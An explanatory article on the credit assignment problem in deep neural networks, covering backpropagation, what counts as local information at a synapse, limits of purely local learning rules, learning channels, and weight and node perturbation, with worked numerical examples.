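# The credit assignment problem in deep networks and the limits of local information

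## What credit assignment is, and what counts as local information

Credit assignment is the problem of working out how much each part of a system contributed to the overall result. In an artificial neural network, the parts are the connections between computing units, sometimes billions of them, and the result is a single number, the error, that measures how far the network's output was from the correct one. Training changes the strengths of the connections to reduce the error, so a training method has to supply a direction and size of change for every connection. Most connections are many layers away from the output, and their effect on the error depends on everything in between.

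Brains face a version of the same problem, since animals appear to learn largely by changing their synapses, the junctions through which one nerve cell acts on another. Baldi and Sadowski (2015) point out in *A Theory of Local Learning* that if a synapse were magnified a million times, to the size of a fist, the tennis racket or violin bow it helps to control would be 1,000 miles away.

### A layered network

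In a layered network signals run in one direction. The bottom layer holds the input, for example the brightness of each pixel in a photograph, and the top layer holds the output, for example a score for each kind of object that the photograph might show. The layers in between are the hidden layers. The units, or neurons, of each layer compute their activity from the layer below in two steps:

sᵢ = Σⱼ wᵢⱼ aⱼ

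aᵢ = f(sᵢ)

Here aⱼ is the activity of neuron j in the layer below, and wᵢⱼ is the weight, or strength, of the connection from j to i (the receiving neuron's index comes first). Neuron i multiplies each incoming activity by its weight, adds the products into a summed input sᵢ, and applies a fixed function f to the sum. A common f turns negative sums into zero and leaves positive sums unchanged. The function must be nonlinear, because otherwise any number of layers could compute only what a single layer can. In neuroscience terms, the connection is a synapse, j is the presynaptic neuron and i is the postsynaptic neuron.

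The top-layer loss E compares the output with a target, the answer that comes with each training example. A standard choice is half the sum of the squared differences, E = ½ Σᵢ (aᵢ − tᵢ)², where i runs over the output neurons and tᵢ is the target for neuron i. The derivative ∂E/∂wᵢⱼ is the rate at which the loss rises as that one weight grows and all the others stay put. These derivatives together make up the gradient. Gradient descent moves every weight a small step against its own derivative, and the learning rate η sets the size of the step:

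Δwᵢⱼ = −η ∂E/∂wᵢⱼ

The derivative is easy to compute for a weight that feeds an output neuron, because the output neuron has its own target, while hidden neurons have no targets.

### Minsky's million decisions

Marvin Minsky named the problem in *Steps Toward Artificial Intelligence* (1961), where he was thinking of game-playing machines. A game of chess ends in a win or a loss, but a vast number of internal decisions lead to that result. Minsky thought that giving each of a million decisions a millionth of the credit would work only if the decisions were nearly independent of one another, and that a machine with such independent decisions would be correspondingly weak at solving problems.

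Minsky's cautionary example was Friedberg's machine for writing computer programs. It generated random programs of 64 instructions, ran them, and after each success raised the chance that the same instructions would appear again in the same places. The machine learned a few extremely simple tasks, but took roughly a thousand times longer than pure chance would have. Minsky argued that credit for a working program belongs to groups of instructions that do a job together, so rewarding them one at a time teaches very little. A weight in a hidden layer presents the same problem, because whether strengthening it helps depends on what neurons in later layers do with the extra signal. Minsky also complained that many people working on "random neural nets" did not see the problem as urgent.

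### The backpropagation recursion

The standard solution for layered networks is backpropagation, which Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams (1986) made famous in *Learning representations by back-propagating errors*. It had several inventors. Rumelhart and his co-authors credit David Parker and Yann Le Cun with finding variants independently. *A Path Toward Explainable AI and Autonomous Adaptive Intelligence* adds Amari and Werbos to the list and traces the term "backpropagation" to Rosenblatt, who built the early one-layer learning machines he called perceptrons.

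The method rests on one intermediate quantity for each neuron, the error signal or delta:

δᵢ = ∂E/∂sᵢ

Delta is the rate at which the loss rises as the neuron's summed input rises. A weight wᵢⱼ can affect the loss only through sᵢ, and sᵢ grows by aⱼ for each unit of extra weight. So the derivative for the weight is a product of two numbers:

∂E/∂wᵢⱼ = δᵢ aⱼ

For an output neuron under the squared loss, δᵢ = (aᵢ − tᵢ) f′(sᵢ), where f′ is the slope of f. For a hidden neuron, imagine nudging sᵢ by a tiny amount. The activity aᵢ then moves by f′(sᵢ) times the nudge. Each neuron k in the layer above receives that movement through the weight wₖᵢ, so sₖ moves by wₖᵢ times as much again, and the loss responds in proportion to δₖ. Neuron i feeds many such neurons, so the effects add up:

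δᵢ = f′(sᵢ) Σₖ wₖᵢ δₖ

Each layer's deltas follow from the deltas of the layer above. Training on one example therefore takes a forward pass, which computes the activities from bottom to top, and a backward pass, which computes the deltas from top to bottom. Every weight then changes by Δwᵢⱼ = −η δᵢ aⱼ. The backward pass uses each weight about once, as the forward pass does, so computing the whole gradient takes a small multiple of the computation needed to run the network.

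For example, a hidden neuron might have one incoming connection, with weight 0.5 and input activity 2. Its summed input is 1, so with the rectifying f its activity and slope are both 1. It feeds two output neurons, which pass their sums on unchanged, through weights of 3 and −1, so the outputs are 3 and −1. If the targets are 2 and 1, the output deltas are 1 and −2, and the loss is 2.5. The recursion gives the hidden neuron a delta of 3 × 1 + (−1) × (−2) = 5, and the derivative for its incoming weight is 5 × 2 = 10. With a learning rate of 0.01, the weight drops from 0.5 to 0.4, the outputs become 2.4 and −0.8, and the loss falls to 1.7.

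The 1986 paper was persuasive because its hidden neurons took on useful roles that nobody had specified. One task was to detect whether a row of six binary inputs was symmetrical about its middle. No single input carries any evidence about symmetry, so a network without hidden neurons cannot do this. After 1,425 sweeps through the 64 possible patterns, a network with just two hidden neurons had learned weights that were equal in size and opposite in sign at mirror-image positions, so the contributions from a symmetrical pattern cancelled out.

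### What the synapse has, and what it lacks

Written out in full, the derivative for a hidden weight has three parts:

∂E/∂wᵢⱼ = aⱼ × f′(sᵢ) × Σₖ wₖᵢ δₖ

The presynaptic activity aⱼ is available at the synapse because it is the signal the synapse transmits. The slope f′(sᵢ) depends only on the state of the postsynaptic neuron, so it is at least available in the same cell. The sum over k comes from outside that cell. In the numerical example, the values available at the synapse were the incoming activity of 2, its own weight of 0.5 and the postsynaptic activity of 1, while the 5 came from two weights and two errors on the neuron's output side.

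In a fully connected network, Baldi, Sadowski and Lu (2016) explain in *Learning in the Machine*, that missing number depends on the network's output, the target, all the weights in the layers above, and the slopes of all the neurons above. The weights matter twice, because they help produce the output and because the backward pass multiplies by them. In a ten-layer network with a thousand neurons in each layer, a neuron in the second layer has about eight million weights above it.

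Each synapse needs less nonlocal information than this suggests. The activity aⱼ already contains everything the weight change requires about the input and the layers below, so only information about the target and the upper layers has to be sent to the synapse. The recursion also shows that each neuron needs only one number, not one per synapse, because every synapse onto neuron i uses the same δᵢ. Baldi and his co-authors use the term "learning channel" for any route that carries this information down from the top.

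### Declaring what is local

Rumelhart and his co-authors wrote that backpropagation's simple weight update "can easily be implemented by local computations in parallel hardware", but they conceded at the end of the paper that the procedure was "not a plausible model of learning in brains". Both claims are defensible, though they seem to conflict, because the meaning of "local" depends on which quantities are assumed to be available where the weight changes.

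Baldi and Sadowski first declare the local variables of a model, the quantities physically available at the synapse. They then define a local learning rule as one that computes the weight change from those variables only. In the simplest case, the variables are the activities of the two connected neurons and the weight itself, so that Δwᵢⱼ = F(aᵢ, aⱼ, wᵢⱼ) for some function F. At the output layer, one may add the target tᵢ. Backpropagation is a very simple local rule if the model counts δᵢ as a signal delivered to the neuron, and non-local otherwise. The definition does not settle any biological question by itself, but it requires anyone who proposes a rule to state every signal that must be delivered for the rule to work.

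Their paper compares several well-known rules, which differ mainly in this respect:

| Rule | Weight change, up to a constant | Needed besides the two neurons' states and the weight |
|---|---|---|
| Hebb | aᵢ aⱼ | nothing |
| Oja | aᵢ aⱼ − aᵢ² wᵢⱼ | nothing |
| Perceptron | (tᵢ − aᵢ) aⱼ | the neuron's own target |
| Delta rule | (tᵢ − aᵢ) f′(sᵢ) aⱼ | the neuron's own target |
| Backpropagation | −δᵢ aⱼ | the error signal δᵢ |

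Hebbian learning takes its name from the psychologist Donald Hebb, who proposed in 1949 that the connection between two cells strengthens when one repeatedly helps to fire the other. Hebb's book contains no equation, and people have since applied the word "Hebbian" to so many rules that Baldi and Sadowski would rather drop it. Oja's version of the rule subtracts a term to stop the weights from growing without limit.

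Whether a learning rule is local does not depend on whether it uses a target. The perceptron rule is supervised but still local, as long as each neuron has access to its own target. An unsupervised rule is non-local if it uses the activity of a distant neuron. The problem in deep networks is that only the output layer has targets. Baldi and Sadowski prove that a network cannot, in general, learn complex functions if every hidden layer updates each weight using only that weight and the activities of the two neurons it connects.

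The synapse therefore needs a further signal. *Brain-Inspired Machine Intelligence* (Ororbia, 2023), a survey of alternatives to backpropagation, classifies learning rules by the source of the signal that drives the weight change. Hebb's rule is a two-factor rule because it multiplies presynaptic by postsynaptic activity and uses no outside signal. A three-factor rule combines presynaptic activity, the state of the postsynaptic neuron and a third signal that modulates the other two. Backpropagation has this form if the sum Σₖ wₖᵢ δₖ is treated as a signal delivered to the neuron. Most proposed replacements keep the form but use a third signal that is easier to supply.

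### What backpropagation takes for granted

Apart from the arithmetic, the recursion relies on four conditions that a physical network has to meet somehow:

- A non-local error must reach each hidden neuron, although the network's forward connections do not carry it.
- The backward pass must use exact copies of the forward weights, a requirement that goes by the name of weight transport.
- Learning needs a separate backward phase, and a layer cannot change its weights until the forward pass has reached the top and the errors have come back down to it, which is update locking.
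- The activities from the forward pass must stay in storage until the errors arrive.

Ororbia points out that weight transport is awkward in a brain because a chemical synapse passes signals in only one direction. An error would have to return through a different set of synapses, and their strengths would have to match those of the forward set. Whittington and Bogacz (2019) note in *Theories of Error Back-Propagation in the Brain* that two-way connections between cortical neurons are much more common than expected by chance, but some connected pairs lack them, and even where both directions exist, something would have to keep their strengths equal. Baldi and colleagues add that the match has to hold throughout learning, while the forward weights keep changing, so matching them once early in development would not be enough.

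Update locking and storage are further problems. The network has to alternate between its forward and backward phases on a precise schedule, but Ororbia argues that real neurons compute without an external clock. Each neuron would also have to store its activity from the forward phase, and in networks that process sequences, its activity over the whole sequence.

Francis Crick raised doubts of this kind in *Nature* three years after the 1986 paper. In *The recent excitement about neural networks* (Crick, 1989), he granted that the new algorithms' remarkable properties had seemed to promise a fresh approach to the brain, but objected that most of the networks were "unrealistic in important respects". Whittington and Bogacz describe the view that backpropagation is too complicated for a brain to implement as a dogma that held for about thirty years, and they think newer models have overturned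 it.

People who accept the objections still disagree about which is the most serious. For Baldi and his co-authors it is perhaps the copied weights, while Whittington and Bogacz treat the missing local error as the central problem. The missing local error seems the better place to start, because every rule that trains hidden layers towards a target has to get some information about that target to those layers, whereas copied weights are a problem only for a rule that sends errors back through them.

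### Who has to live with the constraint

The constraint applies to any system that stores its memory where it does its processing. Brains do this, as do neuromorphic chips, which imitate brains by storing weights beside the circuits that use them. In such a system, a learning rule that uses a distant number requires a physical wire to carry it and some energy to send it.

Ordinary processors don't have this restriction. A graphics processor keeps weights and activities in shared memory, and the backward pass reads the forward weights from the same addresses, so weight transport takes almost no extra work. Storage still takes memory and update locking still causes waiting, but engineers can accommodate both. In *The Forward-Backward Disconnect*, Al Mubasher and Awad (2026) surveyed network designs from recurrent and attention-based models to spiking ones, whose neurons communicate in brief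 pulses. They found that although designs had multiplied, training at the largest scales still relied on backpropagation or close relatives of it.

They attribute part of this to the machines. Mainstream accelerators suit large, dense blocks of arithmetic, and scattered local updates tend to leave much of the hardware idle. Backpropagation's success on these machines is therefore weak evidence about which rule would do best on a chip with no shared memory. Neuromorphic chips suit local updates, but according to Al Mubasher and Awad, the chips alone do not provide a scalable way to assign credit.

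## Why identical local data can call for opposite weight changes

The derivative for a hidden weight contains a sum over the neurons above, and that sum is not available at the synapse. No other formula can compute the derivative from the local variables alone, which can be shown with a network of just two hidden neurons.

### A network small enough to check by hand

Two hidden neurons with activities h₁ and h₂ feed one output neuron through the weights v₁ and v₂. All the neurons pass their summed inputs on unchanged, so the output is

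y = v₁h₁ + v₂h₂

With a target t, the loss is E = ½(y − t)². A nudge to h₁ moves y by v₁ times as much, which gives

∂E/∂h₁ = (y − t) v₁

Neuron 1 has a single incoming connection, with weight w = 1. Its input is also 1, so its activity h₁ is 1 and the loss gradient ∂E/∂w equals ∂E/∂h₁. Neuron 2 has its own input and weight, neither connected to neuron 1. The synapse onto neuron 1 therefore has the same local data in every row of this table: input 1, weight 1 and activity 1.

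| What differs from the baseline | y | y − t | Derivative for w | Step that lowers the loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (v₁ = v₂ = h₂ = t = 1) | 2 | 1 | +1 | weaken w |
| h₂ = −1 | 0 | −1 | −1 | strengthen w |
| t = 3 | 2 | −1 | −1 | strengthen w |
| v₁ = −1 and t = −1 | 0 | 1 | −1 | strengthen w |

At the baseline, the output is too high, so neuron 1 should contribute less. When neuron 2 switches from 1 to −1, the output drops below the target, so neuron 1 should contribute more. Changing only the target also reverses the sign of the derivative, even though every activity and weight in the network stays the same.

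The last row shows that sending the output error to the hidden neurons would not solve the problem. The output is too high by 1, as at the baseline, so a signal carrying y − t would be identical in both cases. But neuron 1 now pushes the output down, so strengthening w brings the output closer to the target. The correct change to w therefore depends on the outgoing weight as well as the output error.

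Guessing the wrong direction for a weight change increases the loss. With a learning rate of 0.1, the correct step at the baseline changes w from 1 to 0.9 and lowers the loss from 0.5 to 0.405. The same step in any of the other three rows raises the loss from 0.5 to 0.605.

Neurons after the hidden layer can also block a weight's effect on the output. Suppose the output is y = max(0, h₁ + h₂) and the target is 1. If h₂ = 1, the output is 2 and the derivative for w is again +1. If h₂ = −3, the sum is −2, so the output is 0 and small changes to w don't affect it. The derivative is then 0, even though the output misses its target by 1. Neuron 1 could reduce the error only if w grew past 3, but the gradient doesn't indicate this.

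A local rule F(input, activity, weight) always returns the same number for the values (1, 1, 1). The correct derivative for those values can be +1, −1 or 0, depending on the rest of the network, so no F can be correct in every case. In *Synaptic Plasticity Dynamics for Deep Continuous Local Learning (DECOLLE)*, Kaiser, Mostafa and Neftci (2020) list the information that a local rule lacks in a deep network: the activity of other neurons, their errors and their temporal history. They conclude that local information alone cannot be used to infer how a change in a deep neuron's activity will affect the top-layer loss.

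The output weights do not have this problem. As *Computational models of learning and synaptic plasticity* (2024) points out, gradient descent on the squared loss of a linear output neuron is the delta rule.

A learning rule does not have to reproduce the gradient, however. For small steps, the loss falls whenever

Σ (∂E/∂w) Δw < 0

where the sum runs over all the weights in the network. Bredenberg and Savin (2023), in *Desiderata for normative models of synaptic plasticity*, use this inequality as the test of whether a rule improves performance. For the single weight w, no local rule passes in every row of the table, because a nonzero F(1, 1, 1) has the wrong sign in at least one of them. But the output weights can follow their exact derivatives, and their contribution to the sum may outweigh a wrong step in w. A network with purely local rules in its hidden layers may therefore still reduce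 its loss, and the table does not settle how far it can get.

### Whether a neuron's outgoing weights are local to it

Anatomy casts doubt on one possible reply to the table's last row, that v₁ belongs to neuron 1 because it is the strength of that neuron's own connection. The synapse with strength w is on neuron 1's dendrites, the branches where a cell receives its inputs. The synapse with strength v₁ is at the far end of neuron 1's axon, the fibre that carries its output, on the dendrites of the output neuron. Baldi and Sadowski note that the two sites are generally far apart, so information would have to cross the whole cell to get between them. They don't rule this out, because molecular signals travel between a neuron's synapses and its nucleus, and signals could in principle cross a synapse in both directions. But they know of no direct evidence that brains use the same connections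 both ways.

Bredenberg and Savin find no evidence that the brain shares weights between forward and backward pathways. They also call locality "a slippery concept", mainly because nobody has a full list of the chemical and electrical signals available at a synapse.

In *Formalizing locality for normative synaptic plasticity models*, Bredenberg, Williams and colleagues tried to replace such case-by-case judgements with a formal test. They treat a network as a joint probability distribution over all its activities and weights. A variable is local to a weight if changing the weight would alter the probability of that variable's value, given the values of everything else. For a weight in a layered network, the local variables are the postsynaptic neuron's activity, the activities of all the neurons feeding it, and the other weights onto it. Other neurons in the same layer and everything in the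 layers above are not local.

This test counts more variables as local than the three in the table, but that makes no difference there because neuron 1 has only one input. The quantities that varied, h₂, t and v₁, all fail the test. The paper warns that the test is only as good as the distribution used, and that for some unusual distributions any update would count as local.

A local rule that could also use v₁ would still fail, because in the second row of the table v₁ has its baseline value and the derivative flips anyway. A rule that used both v₁ and the output error would be right throughout the table, where their product is the derivative, but it would fail in the network with the rectifying output. When h₂ = −3, the error is −1 and the outgoing weight is 1, so the rule would strengthen w even though small changes to w have no effect. In a deeper network, each neuron that neuron 1 feeds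 has its own error signal, and the outgoing weights are of no use without those signals.

A neuron might instead have a separate incoming connection whose strength matches that of its outgoing one. *Relaxing the Constraints on Predictive Coding Models* (2020) tested this in networks where errors come back through a separate set of weights, which started out random and changed by a Hebbian rule. Accuracy was almost identical to that of networks with exact copies of the forward weights, for two choices of the nonlinear function f, on the image sets MNIST (handwritten digits) and FashionMNIST (clothing). These tasks are easy, but the results show that a network can acquire the equivalent of v₁ by local means if it already has backward connections and a source of errors for them to carry.

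### What hidden layers miss without the target

Baldi and Sadowski ask how far a network can get if its hidden layers receive no information about the target. In this arrangement, which they call *deep local learning*, each hidden weight follows a local rule F(aᵢ, aⱼ, wᵢⱼ), while the top layer may also use the targets. They state as a "Fact" that if the loss and the neurons' functions are differentiable, then in most cases deep local learning cannot find weights at which the gradient is zero. The gradient is zero at every minimum, so in those cases the network cannot reach even a local minimum of the loss.

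The proof takes five steps:

1. Over M training examples, the derivative for a hidden weight is the average of δᵢaⱼ, the error signal times the presynaptic activity.
2. The error signal depends on the targets and on the weights above. The presynaptic activity depends on the inputs and on the weights below.
3. At a minimum, this average is zero for every weight. The targets appear in that condition, so hidden weights that satisfy it for one set of targets will usually fail for another.
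4. Under deep local learning, the changes in the lowest hidden layer depend only on the inputs and that layer's own weights. The next layer receives its input from the lowest one, so its changes don't depend on the targets either, and the same goes for every hidden layer above it.
5. The hidden weights therefore end up the same whatever the targets were, and can satisfy the condition in step 3 only by luck.

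Suppose each input is a pair of numbers, where x₁ is 2 or −2, x₂ is 1 or −1, and all four combinations are equally common. A single hidden neuron computes h = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and the output neuron multiplies h by a weight v. Oja's rule turns the incoming weights towards the direction in which the inputs vary most, so w₁ ends at 1 or −1 and w₂ ends at 0.

If the target is x₁, setting v = 1 makes the loss zero. If the target is x₁ + x₂, the best choice is still v = 1, but the output is off by 1 on every example, so the loss is 0.5. The derivative of the loss with respect to w₂ is then −1, so strengthening the connection from x₂ would help. Setting all three weights to 1 would remove the error completely, but Oja's rule leaves w₂ at zero because x₂ varies less, regardless of how much the task depends on x₂.

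Baldi and Sadowski qualify the Fact with "in most cases" because it has exceptions. They describe their result as "correct at a level that would satisfy a physicist" but not completely tight mathematically, because they cannot list every exception. One exception is a training set so small that the top layer can memorise it even when the hidden weights are random. Another is data generated by a network whose deep weights are random or depend only on the inputs.

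The small case becomes an exception if it has a second hidden neuron. If one neuron passes on x₁ and the other x₂, the output neuron can combine them to reach zero loss on either task, even though the hidden weights were learned without any information about the target. Two neurons that each followed Oja's rule would not achieve this, because both would settle on x₁ unless an additional mechanism made them differ.

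### How much a target-blind layer can still learn

Baldi and Sadowski's simulations show how easily small problems can mislead. They trained threshold neurons, which output 1 or −1, on Boolean functions, which map a few binary inputs to one binary output. A single layer trained with targets learned 14 of the 16 functions of two inputs. The two failures were XOR, which is true when the inputs differ, and its opposite, and no single layer can compute either. With an added hidden layer trained by an unsupervised local rule, the network learned all 16. For three inputs, the added layer raised the count from 104 to all 256 functions.

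The number of functions learned was the same for the simple Hebb rule, Oja's rule and a new rule the researchers devised. They counted a function as learned if any of several random starting points succeeded, so some of the success came from trial and error. They included the experiment to show how such results raise "false hopes".

There are 2 to the power 2ᴺ Boolean functions of N inputs, but a single threshold neuron can compute at most 2 to the power N² of them. With ten inputs, that is at most 2¹⁰⁰ out of 2¹⁰²⁴. So even with a perfect learning rule, an output neuron can learn very few of these functions unless the hidden layers turn the inputs into something it can use. Baldi and Sadowski report that purely local schemes also fail on MNIST whatever the rule and settings, but they give no data for this.

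Baldi and Sadowski state in their abstract that deep local learning cannot learn complex input-output functions, but their proof shows only that such a network usually stops somewhere other than a minimum. It does not quantify how much worse that point is. A 2017 paper by Baldi and colleagues makes the more careful claim that deep local learning cannot learn complex functions "in any optimal way". The Fact covers some respectable methods, including stacks of autoencoders, which are networks that learn to reproduce their own inputs from unlabelled data. Baldi and Sadowski accept that such methods can compress data or give a network good starting weights, but deny that they can complete its training.

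More recent work fits the careful version. *Rethinking Hebbian Principle* (2025) introduced SPHeRe, which trains a network block by block without labels or any signal from the blocks above. It adds a constraint that pushes neurons towards uncorrelated features, which the two-neuron example lacked. SPHeRe gave the best results among Hebbian-inspired unsupervised methods, and its features transferred well to other tasks. The researchers recommend it for pre-training, the stage before a network learns a task from labels.

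In an August 2026 survey, Al Mubasher and Awad found no published case of a strictly local rule matching backpropagation on the full ImageNet-1k image benchmark, or on a GPT-class language model with comparable computing power. They don't count a rule as strictly local if it relies on backpropagation-style error signals, even ones sent through random weights. The lack of a published case is weaker evidence than a proof, but it is what the proof would lead us to expect for rules that never use the target.

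### Local rules that the proof does not cover

The fourth step of the proof assumes that activity flows only upwards. If connections also run downwards, the target can affect the activities of hidden neurons, and a rule that uses only those activities is no longer blind to it. Boltzmann machines, networks of randomly switching units with equal weights in both directions, work this way. Their learning rule is

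Δwᵢⱼ ∝ ⟨aᵢaⱼ⟩ clamped − ⟨aᵢaⱼ⟩ free

The angle brackets denote averages. The clamped average is taken while the data fix the network's visible units, and the free average is taken while the network runs by itself. The rule uses only the activities of two connected units, yet it performs exact gradient descent on the mismatch between the network's distribution and that of the data.

Baldi and Sadowski don't regard this as an exception, because the connections carry target information from the visible units to the hidden ones. However, the network has to settle into equilibrium to obtain each average, and they are unsure how the computation required grows with network size. Their argument also applies to recurrent networks, where information about a target has to reach the weights that acted at earlier times.

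The proof also does not apply to rules that give every layer label information directly. In the Forward-Forward algorithm, which Geoffrey Hinton proposed in 2022, each layer has its own loss and receives no error from other layers. The layer computes a "goodness" score from its activities, such as the sum of their squares. Training raises this score for positive examples, such as an image paired with its correct label, and lowers it for negative examples, such as an image paired with a wrong label.

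In *The Price of Locality*, Wu, Liu and Chen (2026) compared local learning methods with backpropagation on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Backpropagation reached 95–96% accuracy in networks of 18 to 56 layers, while goodness-based methods reached only 31–42%. Methods that give each layer a richer loss trailed backpropagation by roughly five to eight percentage points.

The gap grew in language models. Wu and colleagues compared perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text, so that lower is better:

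| Parameters | Backpropagation | Local label loss at each layer | Forward-Forward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 million | 138 | 166 | 516 |
| 30 million | 48 | 64 | 275 |
| 124 million | 28 | 42 | 258 |

All three methods improved with size, but the local label loss went from 1.20 times backpropagation's perplexity to 1.51 times.

The researchers also varied locality directly by dividing a 12-layer image network into blocks and letting errors flow within each block but not between blocks, while keeping the Forward-Forward loss. The best accuracy was 53.0% when each layer was its own block, 76.2% with two blocks of six layers, and 78.7% with a single block of twelve. Ordinary backpropagation reached 85.7%. Most of the gap between 53.0% and 85.7% therefore came from blocking errors between layers, and the remaining seven points probably came from the loss itself.

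Their explanation applies the reasoning of the two-neuron table to whole layers. If two inputs produce nearly the same activities in a layer but need different corrections at the output, backpropagation sends that layer two different error signals. A goodness score depends on the layer's own activities, so two such positive examples produce nearly the same signal. Wu and colleagues prove, under assumptions about the weights, that the activities for different inputs grow more alike with depth, which makes the problem worse in deeper networks. They also show that layers learning at the same time interfere with each other, because each update changes the next layer's inputs. Part of their analysis holds only close to the starting weights, so the measured gaps are better established than the theory.

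*Local learning is all you need* (2026) reaches a more hopeful conclusion from similar facts. Its networks pass no gradients between the levels of their hierarchy, and nothing ensures that an update at one level will benefit the others, but they still learned rich representations resembling those in brains. The two papers measure different things, and a network may develop useful features at every level yet perform much worse on a particular task than one trained with backpropagation.

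### The learning channel and targets for hidden neurons

Baldi and Sadowski infer from the Fact that any physical system that reaches a minimum must contain a learning channel. They call learning that uses one *local deep learning*, a name unfortunately close to deep local learning. Here a hidden weight changes by

Δwᵢⱼ = F(Iᵢⱼ, aᵢ, aⱼ, wᵢⱼ)

where Iᵢⱼ is whatever information about the targets the channel delivers to that synapse. The rule is still local, because the channel has made the signal a local variable. Deep local learning has no such term in its hidden layers.

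The channel needs to send only one signal per neuron, as backpropagation does, and Baldi and Sadowski prove that this is equivalent to giving each hidden neuron a target. In one direction the proof is trivial, since a target is itself a signal. For the other direction, they start from any rule F and ask what target Tᵢ would make the ordinary supervised rule, Δwᵢⱼ = η(Tᵢ − aᵢ)aⱼ, produce the same change. The answer is

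Tᵢ = aᵢ + F / (η aⱼ)

provided that the presynaptic activity aⱼ is not zero. Under backpropagation, F is −ηδᵢaⱼ, so the target is simply aᵢ − δᵢ. In the two-neuron network, where neuron 1 has an activity of 1, its target is 0 at the baseline and 2 in each of the other three rows. Once the channel has delivered the right target, the synapse can compute the right change from what it has.

The formula gives a target for one synapse at a time, so different synapses onto the same neuron may have different targets. The targets agree if F is the presynaptic activity multiplied by a factor shared by the whole neuron, as in backpropagation. If F also includes a decay term that depends on the individual weight, as in Oja's rule, the targets generally differ, so the theorem's equivalence is safest for rules of backpropagation's form.

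The word "target" can also mislead, because these targets give the direction for a small step, not an activity the neuron should reach. If the baseline's outgoing weight v₁ were 2 instead of 1, the output would be 3, the error signal would be 4, and the target for neuron 1 would be −3. Moving the activity all the way to −3 would change the output to −5, much further from the true target of 1 than before.

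Baldi and Sadowski showed that targets don't have to come from derivatives by training a network of threshold neurons, to which backpropagation does not directly apply. The network had to reproduce 100-bit patterns after passing them through a layer of just ten neurons. For each layer in turn, the algorithm tried many candidate activity patterns, ran each one forward to the output, and chose the pattern whose output was closest to the correct one. That pattern became the layer's target, and the perceptron rule then adjusted the incoming weights. For the ten-neuron layer, the algorithm could try all 1,024 possible patterns. For the other layers, it chose among 1,000 patterns that had occurred in training and 1,000 random ones. Training reduced the error reasonably well, but every candidate requires a forward run through the layers above. The output error is also the only guide in the search,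 so in a large layer most possible patterns go untried.

What a channel has to carry varies a great deal between proposals. Bredenberg, Williams and colleagues sorted more than a dozen existing algorithms by the extra variable that each synapse would need, beyond those that pass their test. They found four classes:

- Some algorithms need a reward signal that is the same for every synapse.
- Some need a variable that marks which of two phases the network is in.
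- Some need an error signal for each individual neuron. Backpropagation belongs here.
- Some need nothing extra, but often at the cost of an unrealistic network, for instance one with equal weights in both directions.

Two learning rules may treat presynaptic and postsynaptic activity identically but make different predictions about whether plasticity will follow reward or a neuron's own error. Experiments could use these differences to decide between theories.

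A channel that carries gradient information to neurons may fail even if it is correct on average. *On the stability of learning* (2026) examines channels that deliver this information only occasionally and with noise. If the updates arrive too rarely, learning becomes unstable, and standard ways of reducing noise ease the problem without removing it.

Finally, a signal that reaches a neuron must still reach the neuron's synapses. Sending one signal per neuron simplifies the channel, but the cell then has to pass that signal from its body to every synapse on its dendrites. Baldi and Sadowski estimate that if a synapse were the size of a fist, the distance would be tens or even hundreds of metres. The signal also has to arrive close enough in time to the presynaptic activity for the synapse to combine the two, though Baldi and Sadowski leave open how close.

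## Weight and node perturbation, which learn from one broadcast number

The simplest feedback signal for learning is a single number sent to every synapse, such as the latest change in the loss. This number can't assign credit by itself, because it is the same whichever neuron caused the change, but it can help do so if each synapse or neuron also makes small random changes and keeps a record of them.

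### Changing every weight at random

Bhatia and Banerjee (2026), in *Watch a Brain Learn*, simulated a creature with four neurons whose wiring is set by three numbers. Before each attempt to steer towards a light, the three numbers change slightly at random. The wiring then shifts in the direction of the random change if the attempt goes better than earlier ones, and in the opposite direction if it goes worse. One creature followed the light expertly after 2,000 attempts. Hundreds of others with different starting wiring converged on the same solution, though some took thousands of attempts. Bhatia and Banerjee compare this with young songbirds, which vary their song and get a burst of dopamine when a variation comes closer to the adult song they remember.

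Researchers call this procedure weight perturbation. In a network with a loss it has four steps:

1. Run the network on an example and record the loss E.
2. Add a small random number ψ to every weight, independently, with mean zero and variance σ². Run the same example again and record the new loss E′.
3. Send the difference E′ − E to every synapse.
4. Remove the random changes, then update each weight by Δw = −η (E′ − E) ψ / σ².

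Each synapse needs only its own ψ and the broadcast number, and it doesn't even use the activities of the two neurons it connects. The rule still follows the gradient on average. For small changes, the difference in loss is the sum of every weight's contribution, Σⱼ gⱼψⱼ, where gⱼ is the derivative for weight j. Multiplying by weight i's own change gives

(E′ − E) ψᵢ ≈ gᵢψᵢ² + Σⱼ gⱼψⱼψᵢ, where the sum runs over all the other weights.

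Over many trials, ψᵢ² averages σ². The products ψⱼψᵢ average zero because the other weights' changes are as likely to have the same sign as ψᵢ as the opposite sign. The average is therefore σ²gᵢ, and dividing by σ² gives the derivative, so the estimate is unbiased.

For example, in the network with two hidden neurons, the baseline output was 2, the target was 1, and the correct derivative for w was +1. Suppose neuron 2 also has an incoming weight of 1 and an input of 1, and each of the two incoming weights changes by 0.1 up or down, so σ² is 0.01.

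| Change to w | Change to neuron 2's weight | Output | Change in loss | Estimated derivative for w |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +0.1 | +0.1 | 2.2 | +0.22 | 2.2 |
| +0.1 | −0.1 | 2.0 | 0 | 0 |
| −0.1 | +0.1 | 2.0 | 0 | 0 |
| −0.1 | −0.1 | 1.8 | −0.18 | 1.8 |

The four estimates average exactly 1, although none of them equals 1. In two of the four cases, the neurons' changes cancel out and w gets no credit. The same calculation gives an average of −1, the correct value, in each of the three variations on the baseline. So the broadcast number distinguishes cases with identical local data, but only over repeated trials.

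### Changing the neurons instead

Every synapse onto a neuron needs the same error signal δᵢ, so perturbing each synapse separately is wasteful. Node perturbation adds one random number ξᵢ to each neuron's summed input. The product (E′ − E)ξᵢ/σ² then averages δᵢ, and multiplying by the presynaptic activity gives the weight change:

Δwᵢⱼ = −η (E′ − E) ξᵢ aⱼ / σ²

Node perturbation is a three-factor rule whose third factor is the broadcast number. A layer of a thousand neurons with a thousand inputs each has a million weights, but node perturbation needs only a thousand random numbers for it, one per neuron.

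Node perturbation, however, requires each synapse to have access to the presynaptic activity as well as the neuron's noise. The neuron must also separate its own noise from whatever arrives from perturbed neurons below. In *Node Perturbation Can Effectively Train Multi-Layer Neural Networks* (2023, revised June 2026), Dalm, van Gerven and Ahmad avoid this separation by using the whole difference between a neuron's summed input on the two runs. Their variant lost little accuracy when both runs were noisy, which matters for brains and analogue chips because their noise can't be switched off.

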